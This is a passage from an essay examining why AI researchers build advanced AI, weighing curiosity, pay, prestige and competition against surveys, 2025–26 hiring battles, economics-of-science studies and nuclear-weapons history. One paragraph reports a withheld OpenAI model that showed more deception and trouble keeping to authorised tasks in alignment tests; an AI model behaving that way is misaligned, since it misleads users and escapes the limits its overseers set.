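A survey from University College London supports this objection. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024. They found that 87 per cent of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks or balanced them, while 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe such as human extinction, as their greatest worry. More people named malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent) or misinformation (9 per cent).

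The sample is a poor guide to the companies building the most advanced systems. About 77 per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and some were social scientists who study AI or scientists who use it in other fields. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that figure seems to include everyone who started the survey. They analysed responses from about 4 per cent of those invited, and acknowledge that respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative. AI has also become much more capable since 2024, so some respondents may have changed their minds.

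A survey of company researchers might not show more fear. O'Donovan and colleagues found that people working in firms were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI. Sun's interviews suggest the opposite about the leading companies, but she spoke to a small group in one city, two years later.

The 3 per cent figure counts only people who gave existential risk as their greatest worry, so it would miss someone who took that risk seriously but worried more about misuse. Another 4 per cent named the problem of keeping AI under human control, and only about 1 per cent said nothing worried them. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which put 41 per cent in a group that saw both high risks and high benefits. Many researchers evidently expect serious harm of some kind and think it is worth risking.

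The survey gives some support to Sun's finding about inevitability. Fifty-one per cent of the researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, is inevitable. Those who agreed were more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but also more likely to worry about existential risk or human control. Two-thirds of all respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects.

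People who favour the curiosity explanation could reply that fascination is what makes researchers optimistic. Teller's enthusiasm for the Super seems to have made him overrate its chances. AI researchers are also much more positive about AI than the British public, though 57 per cent of the public thought the benefits at least balanced the risks. But researchers may know more about the benefits, and people who think AI is harmful probably choose other careers. A single survey cannot separate these possibilities. It would help to know whether the same people became more optimistic after they started the work.

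Most of the researchers in the survey think their work is worthwhile on balance, so the objection is right that irresistible fascination isn't needed to explain why they do it. The objection does not apply to the 9 per cent, nearly 400 people, who thought the risks outweighed the benefits and were still working in or around AI. Some of them may study its harms for a living. O'Donovan and colleagues report what worried these researchers, but not why they stayed.

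## The case that pay, prestige and competition drive AI researchers

Curiosity explains why Hinton worked on neural networks when few people would pay for them, but it explains much less about the researchers who joined once companies were competing to hire them. Some of those Sun interviewed admitted to wanting a financial stake in the future. Since 2025, companies have offered so much that journalists report individual offers and who accepted or refused them, and no comparable record exists for the physicists of 1950.

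These offers show that pay strongly influences which company a researcher works for, but they are much weaker evidence that pay is why she builds AI at all. Competition between companies and between states better explains why anyone spends so much on building it.

### How pay, status and competition work

Pay mainly affects whether researchers join and continue the work. AI companies give researchers much of their pay in shares, usually in stages over several years, so those who leave early lose some of the shares. Owning shares also gives researchers a reason to want the company to grow, which may make it harder for them to conclude that its work is too dangerous. Pay has less effect on whether they propose the research in the first place, since many of the basic ideas are older than the high salaries.

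Status and access to computing power also affect whether researchers join and continue, and they influence what researchers propose. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on building AI in 2025, and that forecasts put 2026 spending at $650 billion. No university can spend that much. A researcher who wants to test an idea on the largest models has to work for one of a few companies and propose projects it will support, much as particle physicists had to satisfy the agencies that paid for accelerators.

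Computing power is hard to classify as a motive, because a company decides who gets it, which makes it an institutional incentive, but a researcher may want it only because the problem fascinates her. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that top researchers say they care deeply about computing power, influence over what their company builds, and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. They might give that answer out of love for the work or love of being important. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science*, found that PhD students who preferred jobs in industry cared more about both salary and access to resources than those who preferred academic careers, and had less "taste for science". Their study came before the AI boom, but it suggests that the desires for resources and money often go together.

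Competition mainly affects decisions to authorise and continue research, because executives and governments decide how much to spend and whether to stop. Most researchers feel it indirectly, through deadlines and job offers. Some also believe that their own company or country needs to win, which can be a personal reason to join.

### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried to catch up with its AI rivals by hiring their staff. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, and invested $14.3 billion in Wang's company (Kopytoff, 2025, *The first big winners in the race to create AI superintelligence*). Meta then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

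Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta had offered some of his employees pay packages worth $100 million, and boasted that nobody of significance had accepted. Within days, several employees left. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote to staff that he felt as if someone had "broken into our home and stolen something", and promised to adjust pay. Chen knew these researchers much better than outsiders did, and he evidently thought more money would help keep the rest.

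Sanders and Schneier mention a reported offer of $250 million over four years to one researcher, who had co-founded a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers. In July 2025, the New York Times identified him as Matt Deitke and reported that he had turned down about $125 million before accepting roughly twice as much. This is unusually close to a counterfactual test, because the same person considered the same job at two levels of pay within a short time. Zuckerberg also met him between the two offers, so the pay may not have been the only change. But Deitke was already building AI agents, and the second offer changed only where he did that work.

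The best-known refusals came from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Jacobs, in *AI engineers reject Meta's $1.5 billion offers*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Zuckerberg approached dozens of the start-up's employees. He reportedly offered co-founder Andrew Tulloch a package that could have reached $1.5 billion over several years, depending on bonuses and Meta's share price. Tulloch and his colleagues all declined. Meta called the figures exaggerated.

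Some of those who refused cited loyalty to their mission, a wish to influence their own company from within, and doubt that breakthroughs should mainly serve advertising or shareholders. Jacobs treats the refusals as a sign that money was coming to matter less to such people. But Tulloch joined Meta a few months later, in October. The founders also owned part of a company that investors valued at about $12 billion that summer, so someone who cared only about money could have refused Meta, hoping his own shares would be worth more.

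Money already earned can also make a new offer less persuasive. The Information, a technology news site, quotes someone who turned Zuckerberg down as saying that many early OpenAI employees "have achieved financial independence already". The person said these employees would think of $25 million as half that after tax. OpenAI's valuation had risen from less than $20 billion to $260 billion in four years. These employees could refuse Meta's money partly because OpenAI's shares had already made them rich, so their refusals do not show that pay was unimportant when they joined.

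### The moves of 2026 and Anthropic's share offering

Researchers kept changing companies in 2026. Around midyear, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. She said being a co-founder was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused job. Days later, news reports said she was returning to OpenAI to work on using AI to improve future AI systems. Several of Meta's expensive recruits had also quickly left, some of them for OpenAI.

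People also change jobs because they are tired or unwell, as Weng's stated reason illustrates. But all three stayed in the field, and none of these moves reduced the number of people building advanced AI.

According to one unnamed source quoted by Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried that new people were coming for the money and not the mission. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* describes how people mocked this worry, since Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI company. The worry is still reasonable. Modest pay gives people who don't believe in a company's mission good reason to go elsewhere, while the highest pay in the industry attracts them along with the believers and makes the two much harder to tell apart.

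Job interviews can't easily establish researchers' motives. The Next Web mentions reports that Anthropic's interviewers test whether candidates fear the technology enough. A candidate who knows this has a reason to sound afraid even if he isn't. In Mills's terms, fear of AI has become part of the company's vocabulary of motive, so what its employees say about their mission is weaker evidence than it would be at a company that didn't reward expressions of fear. Some of the fear is surely real. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies recently signed a letter warning that development could outrun human control, although signing didn't require them to stop work.

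Timing also mattered to some researchers. Axios reports that some wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies went public, and that some expected to lose bargaining power as AI took over more of their work. Such a researcher has a good reason to join this year instead of finishing a long academic project, so money explains the timing of her move even if she would have joined eventually.

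Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, worth about $81 billion. The shares rose 17 per cent on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Employees usually have to wait some months after an IPO before they can sell, so its effect on them is not yet clear.

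When researchers who hold shares in AI companies can sell them freely, many will no longer need a salary. If large numbers then leave AI altogether, that would suggest pay had been keeping them there. If most stay, pay poorly explains why they continue, though it might still explain why they joined. The early OpenAI employees who were already rich kept working, which is some evidence that most will stay. But journalists write about the ones Meta was trying to hire, and may never hear of someone who sold their shares and retired.

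### What a refusal shows

Economists infer how much people value a feature of a job from the pay they give up to get it. If someone takes a job near the sea that pays $10,000 a year less than an otherwise identical job inland, being near the sea is worth at least $10,000 a year to her. Economists call the difference in pay a compensating differential.

The method measures only how much a researcher values the differences between the two jobs. Suppose she earns $10 million a year at OpenAI and refuses $50 million a year from Meta. She must value something about OpenAI at $40 million a year or more, perhaps her colleagues, better models or the prospect that her shares will rise. But both jobs involve building advanced AI, so her refusal doesn't show how much she values that work. To find out, we would need to know whether she would still work at OpenAI for a university lecturer's salary, or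 leave AI if another field offered her $50 million a year.

Hardly anybody makes offers of that kind, so the competition between AI companies for researchers has produced a great deal of evidence about how researchers choose between employers but very little about whether they would leave the field. It is a mistake to treat a refusal as proof of idealism or an acceptance as proof of greed.

### What scientists give up for science

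Studies of other scientists come closer to measuring how much they value the work itself. In the best known, the economist Scott Stern asked in 2004 whether scientists "pay to be scientists" by accepting lower salaries. *Scientific workforce* (Williams, 2015) explains why this was hard to measure. Better scientists tend to get offers with both higher pay and more freedom to do research, so comparing different people's jobs can make it look as if scientists give up no pay for that freedom.

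Stern avoided this by comparing offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists finishing their first research post after a PhD, and collected 164 job offers made to 66 of them. He recorded each salary and whether the employer let its scientists publish, encouraged them to publish, or let them continue their existing projects. The more scientific jobs paid slightly more when he compared offers across people, though the difference was not statistically significant. The more scientific jobs paid about 20 per cent less when he compared offers to the same person. The pattern was similar when he left out academic jobs.

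His model shows what this discount measures. In the version that Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, sets out, a scientist of ability $\gamma$ earns $\gamma$ in a job without science and

$$w = \gamma(1 + \phi\beta - \alpha)$$

in a job with it. Here $\alpha$ is how much she values doing science, $\beta$ is how much extra revenue her science brings the firm, and $\phi$ is the share of that revenue she can bargain for. Doing science lowers her pay only if $\alpha$ is greater than $\phi\beta$. A 20 per cent discount means that $\alpha$ is larger by about 0.2. If science also makes money for firms, and scientists get some of it, they must value science at more than 20 per cent of their pay.

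Stern's results only partly support technical fascination as the motive. Someone may want to publish because she loves the subject, enjoys recognition, or expects publications to help her get a better job later. Williams points out that Stern's results cannot rule out this career motive. Stern also found that jobs with better colleagues and more freedom to choose projects paid less, and wanting that freedom is probably closer to fascination than wanting to publish is.

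Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach found that scientists differ greatly in how much pay they would give up to be allowed to publish. In *The Price of Silence*, 1,400 junior life scientists stated the lowest salary they would accept from firms that differed only in whether they allowed publishing. Some required a large premium to give up publishing, but a significant share cared little about it, and a few seemed to regard it as a burden. More able scientists tended to ask for a larger premium. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), Sauermann and Roach studied the same trade-off among over 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about to enter the job market, and again found that only some were unwilling to give up publishing.

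The answers were hypothetical, and people may be more willing to give up salary in a survey than when they have a real offer. But the variation matters for AI, because a company that keeps its results secret can hire the scientists who don't much mind. An average discount of 20 per cent is also tiny compared with the offers of 2025, so a professor who would give up a fifth of her salary to publish might still leave for a job that pays ten times as much.

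Many young academics have left for industry. Sanders and Schneier cite a 2025 study that used a model based on nearly seven million papers. In it, researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. That comparison combines the effects of youth and success. It fits quite well with the view that institutional incentives lead researchers to join companies, but it does not show which incentive mattered most, since companies offered better computers as well as higher pay.

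### How much money changes a scientist's direction

The economist Kyle Myers studied a different choice, whether people who are already scientists will change research topics. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research mostly on topics that scientists propose, but it sometimes offers money for applications on a particular topic. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these offers to estimate how scientists weigh the money against how far the topic is from their existing work.

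He compared the text of each offer with the applicant's earlier research and looked at who applied. He also allowed for competition, because a large sum attracts many applicants and so lowers each person's chance of winning. Ignoring this would have made scientists look less responsive to money than they were. Even so, how close the topic was to a scientist's earlier research mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1 per cent of scientists closest to a topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile of closeness.

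The abstract of an earlier draft of Myers's paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gave an estimate of the funding needed for a scientist to make a small change of direction (one standard deviation): four times the usual amount, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract describes the amount only as substantial. Myers has since summarised the result as an elasticity of about 0.1, meaning that a 10 per cent increase in expected funding moves a scientist's direction by about 1 per cent.

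This is weaker evidence than it first appears against Forman, who thought that defence money had redirected American physics. Scientists may stay with a subject because they know it well and own the right equipment, rather than because it fascinates them. The money also went to their research, not to them personally. Myers found that the scientists who won these grants changed direction for a long time afterwards, so funding can have a lasting effect on those it does persuade. Forman was also writing about a whole generation, including students who had not yet chosen a subject and had much less to lose by choosing a well-funded one.

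Myers's result helps explain why AI companies can hire each other's staff so easily. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta can do nearly the same work with nearly the same skills, so a large offer doesn't have to make up for much disruption. Paying her to leave AI for another science would probably cost much more, even if she felt no special attachment to AI. Her staying in the field is therefore not good evidence of fascination by itself.

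### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He returned in less than a week. Some people saw the letter as a display of loyalty, while others pointed out that employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and that Altman's dismissal had put the sale in doubt.

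The letter calling for Altman's return cannot show why employees signed it. They had reason to sign whether they admired Altman, thought the board was wrecking the company's mission, or wanted to make money from their shares. Once most colleagues had signed, refusing would also have been awkward. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a board member to remove Altman, signed too and said he regretted his part in the removal.

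If the share sale had closed a month earlier, the number of signatures might have been some evidence of money's influence on the employees. It would also help to know how employees without valuable shares behaved. Even then, the letter would have been poor evidence of whether employees were willing to stop building AI, because they were threatening to continue that work at Microsoft, which had promised to match their pay.

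### Competition between companies and states

Pay explains where researchers work, but companies would not offer such sums unless they expected to gain from having the best researchers or feared what rivals would do with them. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, made a general version of this argument in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Critics of the idea that technology determines history say a new technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

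In his account, any group can ignore a new technology for a while, but if another group uses it to become richer or stronger, the first must eventually adopt it or lose resources to the second. His main example is Japan, whose rulers brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them to stop making firearms. He says the technology was then forgotten for some 200 years, though historians dispute how completely Japan gave up guns. American steamships arrived in 1853 and demonstrated their cannon, and within about fifteen years Japan had a new government determined to modernise.

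The example also shows that a society can remain free to choose for a long time despite competition. Japan did so for about two centuries, partly because it was an island and hard to invade, as Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out. How long an AI company or a country can hold back should depend on how quickly a rival could turn its lead into a serious advantage. A delay of a few weeks may do little harm even if a delay of ten years would be ruinous.

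Dafoe's argument is strongest for decisions to authorise research. Executives who might prefer to go slowly can reasonably expect to lose customers and staff if they do. Governments can similarly fear losing ground to each other, and Dafoe notes that warnings about a country losing its strategic position are still very persuasive in domestic politics. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which makes sense only if officials think it matters who is ahead. Like Truman, these executives and officials don't need to find the research interesting to authorise it.

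The argument is hard to test because people respond to competition they expect as well as competition they have seen. Dafoe accepts that when leaders act on an imagined threat, one could equally blame an ideology of capitalism or national greatness. Lawrence and Alvarez had little more than guesses about Soviet plans when they warned Senator McMahon in 1949. An executive who says a rival will build a dangerous system may be right, but he may also be assuming that the rival would act as he would.

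Dafoe's argument is convenient for his employer, DeepMind, which is competing in the AI race. But he developed it in an academic thesis in the early 2010s, well before he joined the company, so he did not invent it to excuse his job. He also doesn't think competition determines everything. He says he joined partly because a great deal can depend on who is present when leaders make decisions.

Competition explains the first proposals less well. DeepMind's founders set out to build general AI in 2010, when there was no serious race to join. Competition better explains OpenAI. In May 2015, several months before it was founded, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He wrote this in a private email before making the choice, so he didn't invent the reason afterward to justify it.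 However, Musk already distrusted Google's work on AI and was a very receptive audience.

OpenAI became a second well-funded company, which gave Google a rival to worry about. After 2020, some OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic, which gave OpenAI the same worry. Each founder could truthfully say that others were already building AI, but together they increased the competition. Oppenheimer thought American work on the hydrogen bomb had a similar effect, because it gave the Soviet Union a reason to hurry.

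### Whether "others will do it" is a cause or an excuse

Competition leaves AI companies some choice, since at least one has held back a model it had planned to release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal, Reuters's source, described more deception and more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

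OpenAI had strong rivals at the time and still chose to wait. But the decision covered only one release, and the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* (November 2026). A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI may have been protecting its business as well as the public. The episode shows that a leading company could withstand a short delay, but not that it could withstand a halt.

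In an earlier case, Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. If competition was a cause, we would expect Anthropic to change its policy after a rival released a comparable system, as it did.

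"Others will do it" partly explains what companies do, especially when they decide whether to continue over several years. It becomes an excuse when executives use it for decisions that competition does not determine, such as whether to spend another month on testing. Anyone who gives this reason should be able to say which rival would act, how soon, and what harm the delay would do. Latimer could not have done this in 1954, when he said he had not cared about the odds against the hydrogen bomb.

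A company would probably replace most individual researchers who turned it down, but that is not itself a reason to take the job. A researcher who says AI is inevitable but would quit if her salary fell by half is giving an excuse, even if she is right.

The larger the offer a researcher accepts, the harder it is for him to claim that he is replaceable and his choice makes no difference. Meta would not have offered one person $250 million if it believed somebody else could do the work equally well, and Chen would not have compared losing a few colleagues to a burglary if he thought they were easy to replace. Meta may have overpaid, or it may have been paying for speed, in which case a researcher who refused to work on AI at all would delay the technology by months but not prevent it.

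## Projects that had enthusiasm without backing, or backing without enthusiasm

The American hydrogen bomb programme had both absorbing problems and plenty of money, as AI companies do today. The effect of each factor is easier to see when the other is missing. In some nuclear projects the scientists were keen but no government would pay for long. In others a government insisted on a weapon that its scientists were reluctant to build or could not agree on how to build.

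Backing here means money and permission from people with the authority to give them. Enthusiasm means that scientists wanted the project to go ahead, whether out of technical fascination, fear or ambition.

| | Little or short-lived backing | Strong backing |
|---|---|---|
| Keen scientists | The Super, 1945–49; Project Orion, 1958–65; Teller's giant bombs, from 1954; the French hydrogen bomb, 1960–65 | The Soviet 50-megaton bomb, 1961 |
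| Reluctant or divided scientists | No example here | The British hydrogen bomb, 1954–57; the French hydrogen bomb, 1966–68 |

### The Super and Project Orion

The Super had Teller's support between 1945 and 1949 but only a small programme, and it got no further than calculations and a hopeful report. According to *Making Light of the Light Elements*, a history of the project's technical obstacles, Teller, John von Neumann and others saw early on that they also lacked the computing power to find out whether the design would work. With more backing in 1946, physicists might simply have discovered sooner that the design was bad.

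Project Orion is a better test because it lost its backing even though its technical results were promising. Orion was a plan for a spacecraft propelled by nuclear bombs exploding behind it, with shock absorbers to protect the crew. Stanislaw Ulam and a colleague described the idea at Los Alamos in 1955. In 1958 Theodore Taylor, a former weapons designer, began serious work on it at General Atomic, a San Diego company.

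Freeman Dyson, a physicist on Orion, wrote *Death of a Project* (1965) soon after the project ended. He recalled that the former weapons designers in the group "seized happily" on the chance to use what they knew for something better than weapons. Within months they had worked out the basic theory and found the system performed better than they expected. They later produced detailed designs for a ship that could take eight people and 100 tons of cargo to Mars and back.

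In 1959 Dyson and his colleagues flew a 300-pound model on small charges of ordinary explosive. The San Diego Reader's *The amazing San Diego atomic put-put rocket* reports that two models broke up before a third reached 100 feet and came down safely by parachute. Dyson hoped to reach Mars by 1965 and Saturn by 1970.

Orion had trouble keeping a sponsor. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for the early work, which began in response to the first Soviet satellites, but dropped the project in 1960. Taylor then turned to the Air Force, which by law could pay only for military projects. Its officials privately liked the idea of exploring the planets, but each year they had to ask for more money on military grounds. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara found those grounds unconvincing and refused to let the project grow. In 1964 the Air Force said it would continue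 only if NASA made a serious contribution. NASA declined, and Orion ended in January 1965 after seven years and $10 million.

Dyson blamed four groups for the end of Orion: the Defense Department, NASA's leaders, supporters of a nuclear test ban, and scientists in general, who had taken little interest in rocket engines. He thought each had acted for good reasons that had little to do with Orion. NASA's leaders, for example, needed public support and did not want people to imagine a shipload of atomic bombs blowing up over Florida. Dyson was fair to his opponents, but he may have been too confident about the engineering. He wrote that nobody had seriously challenged the technical findings, yet the basic facts had been secret until October 1964, and nobody had flown the ship with a nuclear explosion.

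Loss of backing explains Orion's end better than loss of interest does, although interest had also declined. In an interview for Web of Stories' *Project Orion*, Dyson said that by the time he left, the "real fire" had gone out of the project, and so had the dream that he and his colleagues would fly to Mars themselves.

Dyson later helped end Orion. He came to believe that each round of nuclear tests would only create a need for more, and he testified in the Senate for the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere and in space. In Retro Report's *Freeman Dyson*, he says the treaty "meant death to Orion". He was no longer working on the project, so he had less to lose than Taylor, but he still cared enough to mourn it in print two years later. Oppenheimer's rule does not fit Dyson, who found the project thrilling and then argued for a treaty that would stop it.

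### Teller's giant bombs

In July 1954 Teller told the General Advisory Committee that his laboratory at Livermore was working on two new weapons. According to *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021), one of them, Gnomon, would release the energy of a billion tons of TNT (1,000 megatons), compared with 15 megatons for the largest bomb the United States ever tested. Gnomon would set off the other weapon, Sundial, which would release 10,000 megatons.

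After Teller left, some of the scientists said they were shocked, and one said such a bomb would contaminate the earth. Isidor Rabi thought the proposal was probably an "advertising stunt". He was wrong, because Livermore had produced at least 40 reports on Gnomon by March 1955 and planned to test a prototype the following year. The test never took place. Most of the records are still secret, so it is hard to say exactly why, or whether anyone except Teller was enthusiastic.

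A laboratory could evidently work on a weapon for several years without persuading the government's advisers that it was a good idea. Livermore already had staff and a budget, and calculations cost little compared with a test, so this kind of research needed much less backing than building the bomb.

The Air Force's bomber command wanted a 60-megaton bomb, and in 1957 its commander made it his top priority. President Eisenhower then limited the total yield of the 1958 tests to 15 megatons, which ruled out a full test of the bomb. The Air Force also asked about bombs of up to 1,000 megatons, but in April 1959 its senior officers put off taking a position, partly because the fallout might spread beyond the enemy's borders.

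American interest revived in 1961, when the Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton bomb. A scientist at the Sandia weapons laboratory noted drily that some people now thought "there must be a good application for these things that has escaped our attention". He said the military would like a few, although no known target justified them. These people wanted the weapon before they had a use for it, but they were responding to the Soviet test rather than to an attractive design.

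In March 1963 McNamara formally asked for the largest bomb that a B-52 could carry. But such a bomb would be very hard to test underground, so the government had to choose between developing very large bombs and banning tests in the atmosphere. President Kennedy chose the ban, and McNamara told Congress that the United States had "no great interest" in very large bombs. The AEC kept special bomb casings ready for about ten years in case the Soviet Union broke the test ban treaty, but it never built the giant bomb.

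### The British bomb and its reluctant director

Winston Churchill's cabinet agreed in July 1954 to build a British hydrogen bomb, mainly for political reasons. The French writer Raymond Aron thought Britain was seeking a "certificate of grandeur", and *The Nuclear Certificate*, a British Academy study of cabinet papers, finds much the same motive in what the military chiefs and Churchill told the cabinet. Ministers also hoped that the bomb would give them influence over the United States, which had stopped sharing nuclear secrets with Britain in 1946.

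William Penney, who had to produce the bomb, was a mathematical physicist. He had worked at Los Alamos, watched the bombing of Nagasaki from the air and then walked through the ruins. Cathcart (2004) calls him a "reluctant weaponeer" in *Penney, William George, Baron Penney*. After the war he could have had a chair in mathematics at Oxford, but he took a government post because he felt he could not refuse if the country needed him. In 1985 he told an Australian inquiry that he had expected a nuclear war and had seen a balance between East and West as the only hope. "What I really wanted to do was to be a professor", he said. He was defending his reputation when he said this, but his decision to turn down the Oxford chair forty years earlier supports his claim.

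Penney was still interested in the science. His staff learned that the best way to hold his attention in a dull discussion was to find a mathematical complication, and after he retired he sometimes went back to the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston to work on old problems. He enjoyed the technical work but was uneasy about its purpose, which suggests that a scientist can be both reluctant and fascinated.

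Penney had trouble finding good people. One recruit was John Ward, a distinguished theorist who came to Aldermaston in 1955. Ward recalled that his superiors gave him the "improbable job" of finding out what Teller and Ulam had discovered. According to the London Review of Books' *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, he worked out within six months how radiation from a fission bomb could compress the fusion fuel, but Penney was unimpressed and Ward went back to America. Much of this account comes from Ward himself, and Penney's group already had some idea of using radiation this way. But others at Aldermaston carried on with what Ward had proposed.

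The first tests, in May and June 1957, were disappointing, with two hydrogen bomb designs each releasing only about 0.3 megatons. William Cook, who ran the programme from day to day, had to persuade a doubtful defence minister to pay for more tests. The physicists then strengthened the fission bomb that set off the fusion stage and simplified that stage from fourteen layers to three. On 8 November 1957 the new version released 1.8 megatons, more than they had predicted.

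Britain therefore had a working hydrogen bomb three years and three months after the cabinet's decision. The London Review of Books dated the first success to April 1958, but it published this before the government released the figures. The programme moved quickly even though its director would rather have been doing something else. He had Cook, some able younger physicists and a government that kept paying after a failure. The prospect of an international halt to testing also gave them a deadline.

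### The French bomb

France took eight and a half years to get from its first atomic test, in February 1960, to its first hydrogen bomb test, in August 1968. China took less than three. President Charles de Gaulle began pressing his weapons scientists hard to finish only about two years before they worked out the design.

In the early 1960s, the French hydrogen bomb project mostly had enthusiasm without backing. Billaud and Journé (2008) argue in *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* that scientists at the Limeil weapons laboratory near Paris had wanted to work on the bomb since 1960, but the Defence Ministry kept refusing to pay for it. The ministry was worried about the cost and wanted simpler warheads for its bombers and missiles. De Gaulle was fairly relaxed in 1962 when a minister suggested that a test might have to wait until 1970.

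Pierre Billaud directed Limeil and lost that post in 1966, so he had a motive to blame the government. But de Gaulle partly agreed with him. After visiting the laboratory in January 1966, the president said in his car that nobody could expect the scientists to be more determined than the authorities had been. He then asked whether it was possible to hire capable people.

By that time de Gaulle had realised that China might get the hydrogen bomb before France. He wanted a test by 1968, while he was still in office, because he thought his successors would give up. Few of his colleagues shared his urgency. In September 1966 the prime minister, Georges Pompidou, asked, "What does it matter anyway?" The budget still contained no money for hydrogen bomb research. De Gaulle's ministers threatened the head of the weapons division with dismissal, and the division replaced experienced managers with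 people who knew little nuclear physics. Billaud thought this destroyed the trust that scientists needed to share ideas.

Michel Carayol, a young engineer at Limeil, found the solution in April 1967, when he realised that X-rays from a fission bomb could compress separate fusion fuel. This was essentially the Teller–Ulam design that Oppenheimer had called sweet. Carayol's colleagues were much less excited. Luc Dagens, who led the group working on fusion, told Billaud that it must work but went on developing his own designs. The odd, asymmetrical shape put Billaud off. In September about twenty specialists met and included the idea in the following year's tests, but only alongside two of Dagens's designs.

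Two weeks later William Cook, who had run the British programme, passed France a brief hint through the French military attaché in London, probably because Britain wanted de Gaulle to let it into the European Common Market. The hint confirmed Carayol's approach. Within two days the weapons division had redirected its tests to his design, and eleven months later the first bomb worked. Billaud thinks the hint saved only a month or two, since a test of Carayol's design was already planned.

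The French response to Carayol's idea is evidence about whether an elegant design is enough to attract scientists or whether they also need to believe it will work. Physicists who had wanted a hydrogen bomb for years saw essentially the right design and mostly left it alone for five months, then moved very fast once they had good evidence that it was right. Carayol had described it in a short note with little explanation, so some of them may have missed how good it was. Even so, scientists may find a design strange rather than beautiful until they know it works.

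### The Soviet bombs

The Soviet programme had both keen scientists and strong backing. Andrei Sakharov, one of its leading designers, wrote in his memoirs that he delighted in the physics and believed the world needed a strategic balance. It is unclear from the memoirs alone which mattered more to him, but two attempts to build a giant bomb help show what scientists and the government each contributed.

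In 1955 Avraami Zavenyagin, the minister in charge of the Soviet nuclear programme, proposed a bomb of perhaps 20 to 30 megatons. Scientists had it ready for testing by the autumn of 1956, but officials postponed the test because nobody could predict its effects well enough. Zavenyagin died at the end of that year. The government shelved the project a few months later and ordered the bomb dismantled in 1958, keeping only the huge casing. Wellerstein suggests that the project ended because it had lost its sponsor.

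In July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists that he would resume testing. Sakharov argued that more tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev angrily told him not to meddle in politics. At the same meeting somebody, possibly the young designer Yuri Trutnev, proposed a 100-megaton bomb, and Khrushchev seized on the idea. He was in a crisis over Berlin, had few missiles that could reach the United States, and wanted to look strong.

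Less than four months later, on 30 October, the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history. The designers could work so quickly partly because foreign press reports about gigantic bombs had prompted Sakharov and others to work out a possible design in 1960, and they had come across the old casing. Khrushchev chose an option that his scientists had already prepared, but they could not have tested it without him.

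The design does not seem to have been especially technically sweet. Leonid Feoktistov, from a rival laboratory, was disappointed to find that it was mostly just bigger and heavier, though the designers insisted that it had been far from simple. Sakharov, who managed the project, said he wanted to set a record so large that nobody would ask for another series of atmospheric tests.

Some of what he did supports that explanation, though it sounds like an excuse for building a spectacular bomb. He had calculated that even a "clean" explosion would eventually cause about 6,600 early deaths per megaton. He replaced part of the bomb's uranium with lead, which halved the yield to 50 megatons and greatly reduced the fallout. He was despondent when large tests continued the next year, and later said their continuation had caused his final break with the weapons programme. He may have been both fascinated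 by the project and sincere about wanting it to be the last.

### What these projects have in common

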